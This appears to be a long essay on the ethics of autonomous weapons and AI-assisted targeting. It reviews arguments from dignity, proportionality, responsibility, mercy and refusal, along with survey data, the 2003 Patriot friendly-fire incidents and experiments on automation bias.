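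In *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity* (2018), Amanda Sharkey agrees that autonomous weapons offend against dignity in several ways, but concludes that other weapons and technologies do too, and advises opponents not to rely on dignity alone. Kahn argues more formally that, to justify a ban, its supporters need a property that all autonomous weapons have, that nothing else has, and that is always incompatible with dignity, but they have not agreed on one.

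One reply is to accept the parallel and think worse of the older weapons. Sparrow notes that people often feel uneasy about landmines and anonymous long-range killing. Most states have banned anti-personnel mines by treaty, although mainly because they maim civilians. Extending the same attitude to artillery would be consistent, but the argument would then apply to most modern warfare and not just to autonomous weapons.

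Another reply is that an artillery officer chooses a trench and accepts that whoever is inside may die, whereas a drone's software sorts the people it detects into those to attack and those to leave alone. On this view, a person ought to make that judgement. The difference is real, but the argument oddly implies that using a shell is more respectful than using a drone that checks for a rifle and a uniform before attacking, even though the drone takes more account of the individual.

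A better reply is based on what people could have done instead. During a barrage, nobody can consider each soldier in the trench. A drone's camera may show one man clearly for several minutes, and an operator with a working radio link could look at him and decide whether to kill him. An officer who leaves that decision to software withholds consideration that they could easily have given. This explains why the drone seems worse than the shell, without treating every impersonal weapon as a violation of dignity. The argument doesn't apply when jamming has cut the link or an incoming missile leaves two seconds to respond, because nobody could consider the target in those cases.

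### When the people at risk prefer the machine

People in a war zone may care more about surviving than about who selects the targets. Suppose an army is about to attack a village of 1,000 civilians. An assault by soldiers would kill ten of them, and an attack by autonomous weapons would kill four. Using the autonomous weapons would lower each villager's risk of death from 1% to 0.4%, so it seems strange to insist on soldiers out of respect for the villagers. The historian Brian Williams similarly argued that civilians in Pakistan's tribal areas preferred drone strikes to the Pakistani army's more destructive operations.

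Sparrow replies that such a preference is not real consent, because the villagers did not cause the war and the army is in effect telling them to accept the robots or face something worse. Sparrow also objects to using average human performance as the standard. An army cannot excuse killing two civilians through negligence by pointing out that others would have killed three.

The reply about consent shows that the army cannot use the villagers' preference to justify the attack, but the preference may still be relevant to how the army carries out an attack that is justified on other grounds. If sending soldiers would be permissible, choosing a method that kills six fewer villagers seems to respect the villagers. Their preference does not settle what the army owes the enemy soldiers, who might object to the machines.

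Kahn tries to settle that conflict by ranking two levels of dignity. Basic dignity concerns a person's fundamental ability to direct their own life. Torture and enslavement violate it, and failing to protect civilians when one could have done so probably does too. Expressing contempt for enemy soldiers violates only non-basic dignity, which matters less. Kahn then imagines an officer in a just war who must capture a position. The only soldiers available would probably attack civilians, while advanced autonomous weapons would reliably avoid them. Kahn concludes that dignity permits the officer to use the weapons, and requires it if capturing the position would also prevent large-scale atrocities. Dignity could even require using machines in place of well-behaved soldiers, if the machines were better at sparing civilians.

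The ranking is plausible when it comes to civilian lives. If autonomous weapons would save six villagers, the insult to enemy soldiers is a weak reason to let the villagers die. But Kahn's officer has only two options. Software that can reliably tell soldiers from civilians could also warn a human operator, who would then make each decision. If that arrangement saved as many lives, it would be preferable on grounds of dignity. So saving lives and respecting dignity conflict only where leaving the decision to a human would lead to more deaths, for instance because it takes too long. Kahn wrote in 2022 that there were few if any settings in which autonomous weapons could be expected to outperform well-trained, conscientious soldiers.

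### Is dignity too vague?

People criticised the concept of dignity long before autonomous weapons existed. Kahn quotes Arthur Schopenhauer, who thought that moralists used the "dignity of man" to hide their lack of a real basis for morality. The bioethicist Ruth Macklin called dignity a "useless concept", and the psychologist Steven Pinker called it "squishy" and "subjective". Sharkey names Dieter Birnbacher among those who criticise its use in arguments against autonomous weapons, and is cautious herself, partly because the word is ambiguous.

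Defenders of the dignity objection have tried to make it more definite. Chengeta, in *Dignity, Ubuntu, Humanity and autonomous weapon systems (AWS) debate*, concludes that a robot's power over life and death is inconsistent with ubuntu, a southern African idea that people are human through their relations with others. This gives Sparrow's emphasis on relations a source outside European philosophy. Kahn grounds dignity in personal autonomy, people's capacity to govern themselves by their own values, and argues that attacking non-combatants ignores their choice not to fight. That explanation is incomplete, because a two-year-old has made no such choice but has as strong a claim to protection as anyone.

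A vague moral or legal idea can still be useful. The rule of proportionality forbids "excessive" harm, and armies apply it even though, as Heyns notes, lawyers interpret it with notions such as common sense, good faith and what a reasonable commander would do. People can also agree that some practices, such as slavery, clearly violate dignity while disputing others. Killing a lawful target with an accurate drone is one of the disputed cases. Someone who already thinks it wrong can express that view in terms of dignity, but doing so will not persuade someone who disagrees.

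### The three deaths compared

The farmhouse case shows which requirements distinguish between the weapons.

| Possible requirement of dignity | Missile | List | Drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who can value life gives the order | Yes | Yes | Yes, before anyone knows who will die |
| Someone considers whether this man should die | Yes | Barely | No |
| He can appeal to someone before he dies | No | No | No |
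| Someone can explain why he became the target | Yes | Only if the software shows its reasons | Only in general terms |

The clearest difference is in the second row, considering the individual, and it does not follow the usual boundary between autonomous weapons and decision support. The Strategy Bridge suggests that people who act on a decision-support system's output still respect those affected. That is plausible if the officer reads the soldier's file and could reject the recommendation. If the officer has 20 seconds and 299 other names to get through, the soldier's death has more in common with the drone attack than with the missile strike.

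Small changes to the case have large effects. Suppose the analyst had identified this soldier, and the officer had sent the drone with the soldier's photograph, programmed to attack nobody else. Heyns says that when a machine finds someone by facial recognition, the person who specified the target has already made the distinction, so the machine may not be fully autonomous. The objection from dignity then largely disappears, even though the drone makes the final match without human help. Now suppose the officer fires the missile at the farmhouse because any building in the area might contain soldiers. Nobody has considered the man who dies, even though the weapon is the same as before.

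Dignity therefore gives a reason to have a person consider each individual target whenever feasible, and this reason applies to ranked lists of targets as well as drones. It does not support a ban that covers all autonomous weapons and nothing else. It barely applies to weapons that shoot down missiles or sink uncrewed boats, since these targets have no one aboard. Other reasons for keeping human judgement, such as the possibility of mercy and the risk of a responsibility gap, may not have the same limits.

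### What people in nine countries think

Sparrow's argument from convention requires a widely shared view that sending a machine to kill is disrespectful. The most useful recent evidence comes from *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026), which reports an online Ipsos survey of 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, conducted between 28 January and 2 March 2026. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"). The uses ranged from analysing satellite images to a defence system that detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention. Respondents also rated, on a similar scale, how far they agreed that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control.

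| Average score (1–7) | AI identifies targets for air strikes | AI defence system destroys enemy units by itself | Machines should never decide life and death without human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 4.67 | 3.89 | 6.13 |
| Germany | 4.92 | 4.15 | 6.17 |
| Finland | 4.93 | 4.22 | 6.12 |
| United States | 4.85 | 4.31 | 6.05 |
| France | 5.03 | 4.42 | 6.12 |
| Italy | 5.04 | 4.65 | 6.14 |
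| Spain | 5.22 | 4.87 | 6.09 |
| China | 5.41 | 4.98 | 5.49 |
| Taiwan | 5.38 | 5.06 | 5.71 |

The autonomous defence system was the least popular of the six uses in every country, but its average fell below the midpoint only in the United Kingdom. Respondents also preferred AI that identifies targets to AI that attacks them, by 0.3 to 0.8 points. In the farmhouse example, the public seems to object less to the list than to the drone, although the question did not cover how carefully anyone checks the targets.

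The last two columns are hard to reconcile. Respondents in Spain strongly agreed that machines should never decide life and death without human control, yet on average they rated a system that makes such decisions as fairly appropriate. The wording may explain part of this, because the question described a *defence* system that destroys enemy *units*, which sounds less like choosing a person to kill. Jungherr and colleagues expect that an offensive weapon would have met more resistance from people who object in principle.

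General attitudes to AI mattered more than opposition to lethal autonomy in principle. People who were one standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) more opposed in principle rated the autonomous system 0.17 points lower, while those who saw one standard deviation more benefit in AI generally rated it 0.74 points higher. Opposition in principle made almost no difference to ratings across all six uses together. People who were more willing to accept military force were more supportive, as were those who saw greater risks in AI, perhaps because they feared that rivals would use it.

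The survey probably overstates support slightly. About 12% of respondents rated none of the six uses, mostly because they felt unable to judge, and people who opposed lethal autonomy in principle were more likely to be in this group. The sample also leaves out Ukraine, Russia and Israel, where people have more direct experience of these weapons.

### What repugnance can prove

The results give Sparrow's argument mixed support. The near-universal agreement with the general principle looks like a shared convention. But people within each country disagreed widely about the autonomous system, and only about 5% of the variation in overall support for military AI lay between countries, so the ratings of that system don't look like a shared convention. The taboo on mutilating the dead is a poor parallel if many people would accept the weapon once someone describes it as defensive. Respondents also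 tended to agree that lethal autonomous weapons are morally unacceptable, but they were not asked whether such weapons show contempt for the enemy, which Sparrow needs to establish.

Repugnance can matter morally where the meaning of an act depends on how people understand it. If nearly everyone sees a certain treatment of the dead as an insult, a soldier who knows this and does it anyway is insulting them. Repugnance may also carry some legal weight, since the First Additional Protocol refers to "the dictates of public conscience" in cases that no treaty rule covers. But it cannot show that an act would still be wrong if people felt differently about it. Heyns and Asaro both aim to show that autonomous killing is wrong however people feel about it, so a poll can neither confirm nor refute their arguments. Public tolerance, such as the high ratings in China and Taiwan, is likewise not evidence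 that autonomous killing respects its victims.

Most of the people surveyed also live in countries that are more likely to launch such weapons than to face them. If respect is a relation between enemies, the opinions of the people who face them should count for at least as much. Researchers could describe the farmhouse strike to soldiers and civilians in countries at war, change only how the man became the target, and ask whether one version shows more contempt for him than another.

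## What other reasons are there for keeping human judgement central?

People who reject the argument from dignity may still want a person to decide on each attack. They may think that only a person can weigh civilian lives against a military gain, that somebody must answer for a wrongful death, that killing must be done for the right reasons, or that soldiers need to be able to hold back. Opponents reply that human fear, anger and error already kill many civilians, so insisting on human decisions will lead to more deaths once machines make fewer mistakes.

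### Weighing lives against military advantage

The rule of proportionality requires commanders to compare things that have no common unit. Suppose a rocket crew is firing from beside a block of flats. Destroying the launcher would protect nearby soldiers but would probably kill four residents. The value of destroying it also depends on the commander's plans, and is higher if a convoy has to pass within its range tomorrow.

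Lawyers assess such decisions by asking what a reasonable military commander would have done. *Proportionality under Pressure* (Dorsey, 2025) describes this person as a trained and competent commander in similar conditions who decides in good faith on the information known at the time. The ICRC's commentary on the First Additional Protocol leaves commanders a "fairly broad margin of judgement". Two reasonable commanders could disagree about the launcher, but neither would destroy the whole block to kill one rifleman. Dorsey fears that software will reduce this judgement to a calculation, because a system can only process what someone has expressed as data.

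A defender of automation could answer that what people call "judgement" is often just inconsistency. How many residents are at home at 3 p.m. is a factual question, and software may estimate the number better than a tired officer. In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) oppose fully autonomous weapons but do not rule out that machines might one day analyse proportionality more accurately than people.

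But only the estimate of civilian harm can clearly be called accurate. Investigators can count how many residents were at home, but they cannot check in the same way whether four deaths were excessive. Software trained on commanders' past decisions would learn what those commanders had tolerated. The ICRC warned in 2024 that algorithms trained on overly permissive rules would kill civilians faster and on a larger scale. So even if software produces the estimates, someone still has to decide how much civilian harm a military gain can justify, and others need to be able to question that person's reasons.

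### The casualty cut-off

Armed forces have tried to express part of this judgement as a number. The non-combatant casualty cut-off value is the number of expected civilian deaths above which an officer needs a superior's approval for a strike. With a cut-off of five, the officer on duty could approve the attack on the launcher, but would have to refer an attack that might kill eight people to a superior. The US cut-off was reportedly 30 during the invasion of Iraq and zero at some other times. The Pentagon had dropped the cut-off from its doctrine by 2018.

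The cut-off was meant to send difficult cases up the chain of command, and it does not define what the law permits. An officer whose estimate falls below it must still judge whether the expected deaths are excessive. Four deaths might be acceptable for destroying the launcher but excessive for killing a lookout, although both strikes fall below a cut-off of five.

Dorsey argues that in practice officers can rely on the number instead of asking this second question. One cause is anchoring, the tendency to keep later judgements close to an initial figure. An officer who knows the cut-off is five may regard an estimate of four as low and not ask whether waiting an hour would reduce it to zero. Targeting software could make this worse by attaching an estimate to every target within seconds and presenting the result as the best available option. Dorsey cites an Israeli source who told +972 Magazine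 that, under the limits used in Gaza, "the principle of proportionality did not exist" in practice.

However, numerical limits can also restrain commanders, as when a lower Israeli limit made attacks on junior militants much harder. Without a limit, a vengeful commander might have used the same discretion to kill more people. The problem in Gaza seems to have been that the limits were high and officers treated them as permission. A low limit could still protect civilians if officers had to justify every strike below it.

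### Who answers for a wrongful death?

The best-known argument about responsibility comes from Robert Sparrow, whose view of respect between enemies is a separate objection. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons to surrender. It has not malfunctioned. Perhaps it calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. If a human pilot did this, prosecutors would charge the pilot with a war crime. Sparrow argues that nobody could fairly take the pilot's place:

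1. Fighting a just war requires that someone can bear responsibility for the deaths it causes.
2. The programmers are not responsible if they warned of the risk, or if the machine learned to act in ways they could neither predict nor control.
3. The commander is not responsible if the machine really chose its own target.
4. The machine cannot bear responsibility, because it cannot suffer and so nobody can punish it.
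5. It is therefore wrong to use such weapons.

Sparrow compares these machines to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to fully control them but understand too little to deserve punishment. Sparrow thinks it would be unfair for an army to simply declare the commander responsible, because the commander might then be punished for something they could not control.

In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens propose that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept "blank check" responsibility in advance for whatever the machines do. This removes some of the unfairness, because the person has volunteered. But volunteering to take the blame does not make someone guilty, just as a father cannot serve his son's prison sentence.

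*No Such Thing as Killer Robots* argues that Sparrow's description of the machine is incoherent. If the aircraft makes real decisions, it seems odd to deny that it is responsible for them. Otherwise it is equipment, and the people who built and deployed it made the decisions. The second description fits current weapons better, and Sparrow accepted that the weapons of 2007 were comparable to long-range artillery that may miss its target. An officer who sends a drone into a town knowing that it confuses ambulances with army trucks is reckless, regardless of what the drone's software then does.

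Under the doctrine of command responsibility, commanders are criminally liable for their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known about them and failed to act. Some lawyers want to extend this doctrine to autonomous weapons, but it requires a subordinate who committed a crime, and a machine has no criminal intent. A commander who had no reason to expect the machine's error would also escape liability, though that may be fair, since an honest and careful mistake by a human soldier is not a crime either.

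States are responsible for what their armed forces do with any weapon. Shany and Shereshevsky leave this issue aside, but they cite work applying the principle to military AI and a proposal by the lawyer Rebecca Crootof for "war torts", a system of liability for harm caused by autonomous weapons. Such a system could compensate a victim's family without proof that any individual was guilty. But it would not identify a person to blame, and it works poorly if governments do not admit what happened, as with the Minab school strike.

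Minab also shows that a human decision does not guarantee that someone will answer for a death. People approved the target, but each could say that they had relied on the database or on an earlier reviewer. Sparrow anticipated this problem with the example of a fighter pilot who fires because the aircraft's software has marked another plane as hostile. Requiring a person to approve every strike helps establish responsibility only if that person knows enough to be at fault when a strike goes wrong. The argument from responsibility therefore supports deciding in advance who must answer for the data, the software and the order.

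### Killing for the right reasons

In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015), Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser offer an argument meant to apply however well machines perform. Strawser also defends remotely piloted drones, so he objects to machines making the decision, not to distance from the target. The paper first argues that nobody can reduce moral judgement to a complete list of rules, so computers, which follow lists of instructions, cannot exercise it.

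Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should We Stop Killer Robots* (2015) replies that a machine can learn from large numbers of examples without anyone writing down the principles. This reply is much stronger now because today's language models learn this way. Whether they exercise moral judgement or only imitate it depends on what judgement requires. Some philosophers think it requires consciousness, but Purves and colleagues take no position on this.

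Purves and colleagues' second objection is that even a machine that always chose correctly would not act for the right reasons. They imagine a racist who joins a just war because he wants to kill members of a group he hates. He obeys every rule and kills only lawful targets, yet something seems wrong with what he does. They also imagine a sociopath who follows the rules without understanding why lives matter. An army may recruit a few sociopaths by accident, but deliberately sending large numbers of them to war would be disturbing. Purves and colleagues think autonomous weapons would be like an army of such people.

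The argument compares machines with soldiers who have good motives, but many real soldiers lack them. *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022) argues that a weapon that cannot act for the wrong reasons is morally preferable to ordinary soldiers who will probably, but not certainly, act for the right ones. Two of the three original authors accept part of this. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, Skerker, Purves and Jenkins write that the objection "cuts both ways", because if most soldiers killed from evil motives, a concern with motives would favour machines.

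The objection also applies to a smart landmine that could recognise soldiers, because it would select its victims without having the right reasons. Purves and colleagues admit that the objection doesn't apply to an ordinary mine, which selects nobody, even though the smart mine would spare civilians. They answer that saving enough lives can outweigh the objection, and say the same about autonomous weapons in general.

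Skerker and colleagues instead suggest that soldiers give up their right not to be attacked only to other people who can reason about morality, and that an army cannot transfer this permission to a machine. This would explain why even a lawful target could object to being attacked by a machine. But it is hard to establish what soldiers have agreed to, particularly conscripts, whose case the paper sets aside.

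### Soldiers who hold their fire

The law of war permits soldiers to kill enemy soldiers but never obliges them to. In *Just and Unjust Wars*, Michael Walzer discusses several soldiers who chose not to shoot a lawful target. One was George Orwell, who saw an enemy soldier running along the top of a trench during the Spanish Civil War, half-dressed and holding up his trousers. Orwell admitted he was a poor shot, but he also felt that "a man who is holding up his trousers isn't a 'Fascist'" and was visibly a fellow creature.

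Shany and Shereshevsky build their case on this freedom. They assume that autonomous weapons could obey the law at least as well as soldiers. Even then, they argue, the weapons could attack every lawful target they found, where people would use the permitted force selectively. They cite the philosopher Alex Leveringhaus, who says that killer robots lack "the ability to do otherwise". They value the choice itself, whether it comes from compassion, principle or a whim. As long as a person decides, an enemy soldier can hope to be spared.

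Leaving soldiers free to spare people also leaves them free to murder. The lawyer Kevin Jon Heller objects that anyone who counts acts of compassion must also count the occasions when soldiers felt none and deliberately killed civilians. Suppose that in 1,000 encounters soldiers spare 10 lawful targets out of mercy and unlawfully kill 30 civilians, while machines spare nobody and kill 10 civilians by mistake. Replacing the soldiers with machines would save 20 civilians, but the 10 enemies the soldiers would have spared would die. The real numbers are unknown, partly because armies do not record the shots that soldiers decide not to fire.

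Engineers might also build restraint into the machine, for example by making it hold fire against anyone who is unarmed or running away. Shany and Shereshevsky accept that this would weaken their argument, though they see few signs that states plan to do it. A programmed rule could be more dependable than pity, but it would apply only to situations its designers had foreseen, and they would be unlikely to foresee a soldier holding up his trousers. A system trained on many examples of mercy might handle unfamiliar cases better, but an army would have to want a weapon that sometimes spared the enemy.

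Shany and Shereshevsky do not extend the argument to decision-support systems, because a soldier who receives a recommendation can still reject it. For them, the formal power to choose is enough, even if the soldier is under heavy pressure to agree. By this standard, an officer who spends 20 seconds on a name from Lavender has a choice. But Orwell could see the man's trousers, and an officer who sees little more than a name and a score has little to prompt mercy.

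### Refusing an unlawful order

Soldiers can show mercy by holding back from attacks that the law allows. They can also refuse to carry out attacks that it forbids, and courts can punish them for obeying an obviously unlawful order. At My Lai in Vietnam in 1968, the American helicopter pilot Hugh Thompson landed between US soldiers and the villagers they were about to kill, and helped some of the villagers escape. Leaders who want a massacre normally need many people to take part, and any of them may refuse, delay or tell others.

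Developers could design a weapon to reject unlawful targets. This safeguard might work well against an angry lieutenant, but it would offer less protection against the government that owns the weapon. A government planning an atrocity could order technicians to remove the safeguard from every machine, but it could not change the consciences of 10,000 soldiers. Making the safeguard impossible to remove would create another danger, because nobody could then correct a weapon that wrongly refused to defend people.

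Soldiers' refusal to follow orders can matter even when it is rare, because a leader who expects some officers to object or talk to journalists may decide not to give the order. How often this happens is impossible to measure, since an order that is never given leaves no trace. A sceptic can point out that soldiers rarely refuse. Shany and Shereshevsky acknowledge that soldiers face strong pressure from peers and superiors, sometimes to break the law, and at My Lai far more soldiers took part in the killing than tried to stop it.

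### The case for machines

The roboticist Ronald Arkin starts his argument from how soldiers behave. In *The Case for Banning Killer Robots*, a Communications of the ACM debate named after the view he opposes, he calls the current level of civilian casualties "utterly and wholly unacceptable". He does not favour lethal autonomous weapons as such, and hopes nobody will ever need them. But if wars continue, he believes scientists should use technology to protect civilians better.

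Arkin argues that fear, anger and the desire for revenge contribute to war crimes. A machine has none of these feelings, so it might follow the law more reliably than a person under fire. *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems*, which defends Arkin's position, requires only that such a machine do better than the average human soldier. It cites a 2006 US Army medical survey of troops in Iraq, on which Arkin relies, and calls the number of crimes that troops admitted or had witnessed "staggering". Many of the troops also said they did not know what counted as a war crime.

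The philosopher Duncan MacIntosh goes further and argues that the rule of law itself favours such weapons, because people apply rules with their biases, whereas engineers could make robots into "unbiased engines of legal purpose". This is plausible for clear rules, such as a ban on attacking a marked hospital. It is less convincing for proportionality, because someone would still need to define how much harm is excessive, even for an unbiased machine.

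Others defend a more limited use. *A case for "killer robots"* quotes Susanne Burri's argument that these weapons do not need to be capable of sophisticated moral reasoning, as long as a conscientious commander uses them only where they can recognise permissible targets. Open sea containing only warships might qualify, but a crowded town would not. Sparrow, though a leading critic, concedes in *Robots and Respect* that the case for autonomous targeting is stronger than critics usually allow.

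*The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) adds that if autonomous weapons complied with the law as well as weapons under human control, using them would spare soldiers some of the psychological and moral damage of killing. The article opposes a ban for now but does not claim that armies should use the weapons, all things considered. Albert (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in *A Catholic Security Scholar's Case for Responsible Military AI*, a response to Pope Leo's encyclical. Albert thinks democracies must be ready to use AI in war to protect human dignity, but with much stronger safeguards.

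The most serious objection to insisting on human decisions is that it would cause more deaths. Philosophical Disquisitions imagines a soldier with sound moral judgement who chooses the wrong target 20% of the time, and a machine without moral judgement that does so 5% of the time. Over 100 attacks, using the soldier would mean 15 more attacks on the wrong target, and the soldier's better understanding of morality would not help the people killed in them.

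That comparison leaves out requiring both to agree. Suppose staff propose 100 unlawful targets, of which the soldier would approve 20 and the machine 5. If an attack needs approval from both, at most 5 can go ahead, and only about one if their mistakes are independent. Belgrade and Minab show that mistakes often are not independent, because reviewers rely on the same bad data. Even so, adding a human veto to the machine's check cannot increase the number of wrongful attacks on these targets. The veto can delay or block lawful attacks, so the charge is strongest where that would lead to deaths, such as when a ship has seconds to stop an incoming missile.

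### If machines become more accurate than people

In *Robot warfare*, Madock (2024) tests the main objections to autonomous weapons by imagining an ideal form of warfare that uses them, and argues that prominent objections then lead to contradictions. The test is useful because it sets aside disputes about current technology, but greater accuracy affects some arguments more than others.

The argument from responsibility weakens most as weapons become more accurate. Skerker and colleagues note that if a weapon never made mistakes, it would be hard to see why it mattered that nobody could be held responsible for them. Real weapons will still make some mistakes, and their victims will still need someone to answer for them, but there will be fewer such cases. The argument from right reasons still holds in principle, because an accurate machine might have no moral reasons for what it does. But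 Purves and colleagues accept that this argument carries little weight in practice once machines save many lives.

Better software would only partly answer the argument from proportionality. It could estimate who is in a building and what a bomb would do to it, but it would not settle how many deaths a military gain can justify. People could set a general rule for that before an operation, but they would have to revise it when the commander's plans changed. The argument from mercy also holds unless engineers can reproduce restraint, though Shany and Shereshevsky accept that a dramatic reduction in suffering could override it.

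The argument from refusal becomes stronger as machines improve, because a more capable weapon can carry out an unlawful order as effectively as a lawful one. It also applies to decision-support systems, because they reduce the number of people an operation needs. If two officers can produce a target list that once required 20, there are 18 fewer people who might object or report what they saw. Outsiders know about Lavender largely because a few intelligence officers spoke to journalists.

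## Can people still exercise judgement over what a targeting system recommends?

The arguments for human judgement assume that the person who approves an attack might have refused it for good reason. If an officer would approve almost anything on the screen, their approval provides no safeguard. In *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment*, Marijan warns that judgement in war may become "procedural rather than genuinely reflective" as AI speeds up targeting.

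### How approval becomes a formality

Lack of time is the simplest obstacle to judgement. In ten seconds an officer can read a recommendation but cannot check it. More time helps only if the officer has something to compare the recommendation with. The people who reviewed the Minab school had the same outdated record as everyone else, so more time with it would not have revealed the mistake.

Trust in the machine also discourages checking. Suppose a system is right 98 times in 100 and a proper check takes ten minutes. An officer who checks everything will spend more than eight hours, on average, finding each error. That can make it seem reasonable to check less, which lets errors through. *What is Human in Judgment*, by Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), cites a research review on this point. (This is Lauren Kahn, not the Kahn who wrote about dignity.) The review found that people made more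 errors of over-reliance when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Making a system more accurate can therefore make people less likely to catch its remaining errors.

Repetition has a similar effect. Military Times' *The military's fabled 'human in the loop' for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026) describes a radiation-therapy machine that often halted with a poorly explained error message and told operators to "press P to proceed". The messages rarely indicated a real problem, so operators got used to restarting the machine dozens or hundreds of times a day. During a real malfunction, one operator restarted it several times and unknowingly delivered repeated overdoses.

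Fear of blame may add to the pressure to approve strikes. An officer who rejects a warning about a rocket launcher will have to explain that choice if the launcher then fires on friendly troops, while one who approves a mistaken strike can say that they followed the procedure. But Kahn and colleagues also cite psychological research showing that people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, which should make officers more willing to hold back. Much probably depends on what a unit treats as normal, because officers have to explain a refusal when approval is routine.

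### How many minutes for each target?

US forces struck about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran. The number of people who reviewed those targets is not public. According to Kahn and colleagues, the 18th Airborne Corps had earlier used Maven to run a targeting cell of 20 people that performed about as well as one with more than 2,000 support staff had during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

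Suppose that a cell of 20 had to review 1,000 targets in a single day, on these assumptions:

- All 20 people review targets and do nothing else.
- Each of them works for 12 hours without a break.
- Only one person reviews each target.

The cell then has 20 × 12 × 60 = 14,400 minutes of working time, or about 14 minutes for each target. If two people have to check each target separately, and reviewers spend half their shift on other work, each check can last less than four minutes. Giving every target an hour of one person's time would take 84 reviewers.

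The 14-minute figure is not an estimate of what happened in Iran, where much of the planning came long before the war and staff had days for the final review. Over three days, the same 20 people would have had 43 minutes for each target. Even 14 minutes is far longer than the 20-second checks reported from Gaza, although Kahn and colleagues think those reports were probably wrong. But a smaller staff and a faster cycle both leave less time to review each target, and armed forces present both as benefits of AI.

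### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The best-documented case of people failing to correct a targeting system predates modern AI. During the invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air-defence missiles shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen.

The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March 2003. The Patriot's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile (a weapon that homes in on radar) flying straight at the battery. The crew sent an electronic request for identification and got no reply, probably because the aircraft's transponder had lost power. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired.

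The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) reports that the missile crew broke no rules. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could not see the wider picture of aircraft in the area. Their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

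*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how Patriot commanders tried to give themselves a chance to check targets before firing. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s. Batteries stayed in automatic mode, but crews kept their launchers on standby so that they could not fire. Radar interference later produced a false track of a ballistic missile. A battalion-level officer ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that crews should prepare. Because the system was in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. There was no ballistic missile to intercept, and the Patriot missile locked on to a US Navy F-18 instead.

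An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not stopping the engagement after launch. Hawley thought this unfair because the crews in both cases had done what the Army trained them to do. The officer's order caused the launch, but the officer did not know that it would. A record that a human gave the command would not show whether that person had decided to shoot.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, blamed several failures, including poor identification equipment and weak links between units. It also found that Patriot's largely automatic operation was better suited to heavy missile attacks than to the war in Iraq. Patriot engaged nine enemy missiles in a month when coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties. If the software had mistaken one flight in 1,000 for a missile, crews would have seen 41 false alarms and nine real missiles. Patriot's record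 against missiles was therefore a poor guide to how far crews should trust it when so many friendly aircraft were flying.

An Army briefing, reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), recommended running the Patriot system manually. Hawley doubts that a person at the controls is enough, because an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic. In Hawley's experience, officials accepted little more than "a warm body" at the console as meeting the requirement for "positive human control". The Army later taught crews how to question the system's classifications, but by 2017 it had not substantially lengthened their training.

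Patriot crews had to decide within a minute whether they were under attack. Staff who approve a planned strike on a building usually have longer, so the Patriot shootdowns are better evidence of how people judge a system's recommendations in an emergency than of how they review a list of targets.

### Experiments on automation bias

Unlike accident reports, experiments can measure how often people follow bad advice. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) tested 135 people at a university and 423 online. Participants saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, marked with symbols for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random, and they could change it before choosing whether to fire a simulated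 missile.

When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their answer 58% of the time in the first experiment and 67% in the second. Their accuracy in those cases fell from 72% to 54% in the first and from 65% to 41% in the second. The robot had told them it could make mistakes. A plain robot that communicated by text box changed almost as many minds as a humanoid one with facial expressions.

These effects are large, but participants had little choice but to trust somebody. Once the symbols disappeared, they had only an uncertain memory of them, and nobody told them whether their earlier answers had been right. Holbrook and colleagues stress that the task does not resemble real military procedures and that future studies should include people with relevant expertise. The results are most useful for measuring how much people defer when they have no independent information.

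An earlier study, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile from features they could check, such as the shape of the wings and tail. Participants had seven or ten seconds for each of ten aircraft. They then usually received advice from either a human analyst or an AI, which could be wrong, and could change their answer. The predicted chance of switching after AI advice was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those in the middle, and 16% for those with the most. A little familiarity seemed to increase deference. However, switching was not necessarily a mistake, since the advice could correct a wrong answer.

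Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier sample who had attended university and were 25 or younger. To measure errors, they used only the easier rounds, in which a careful participant could see the right answer. Across these rounds, including those in which the AI was right, cadets switched to a wrong answer on its advice 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the comparison group. In a statistical model, the estimated chance of following the AI's advice when it was wrong was 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the comparison group.

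The cadets also paid more attention to evidence of an adviser's quality. They switched almost twice as often when they read that the adviser had been tested extensively as when they read that it was still in training. This information made almost no difference to how often the public switched.

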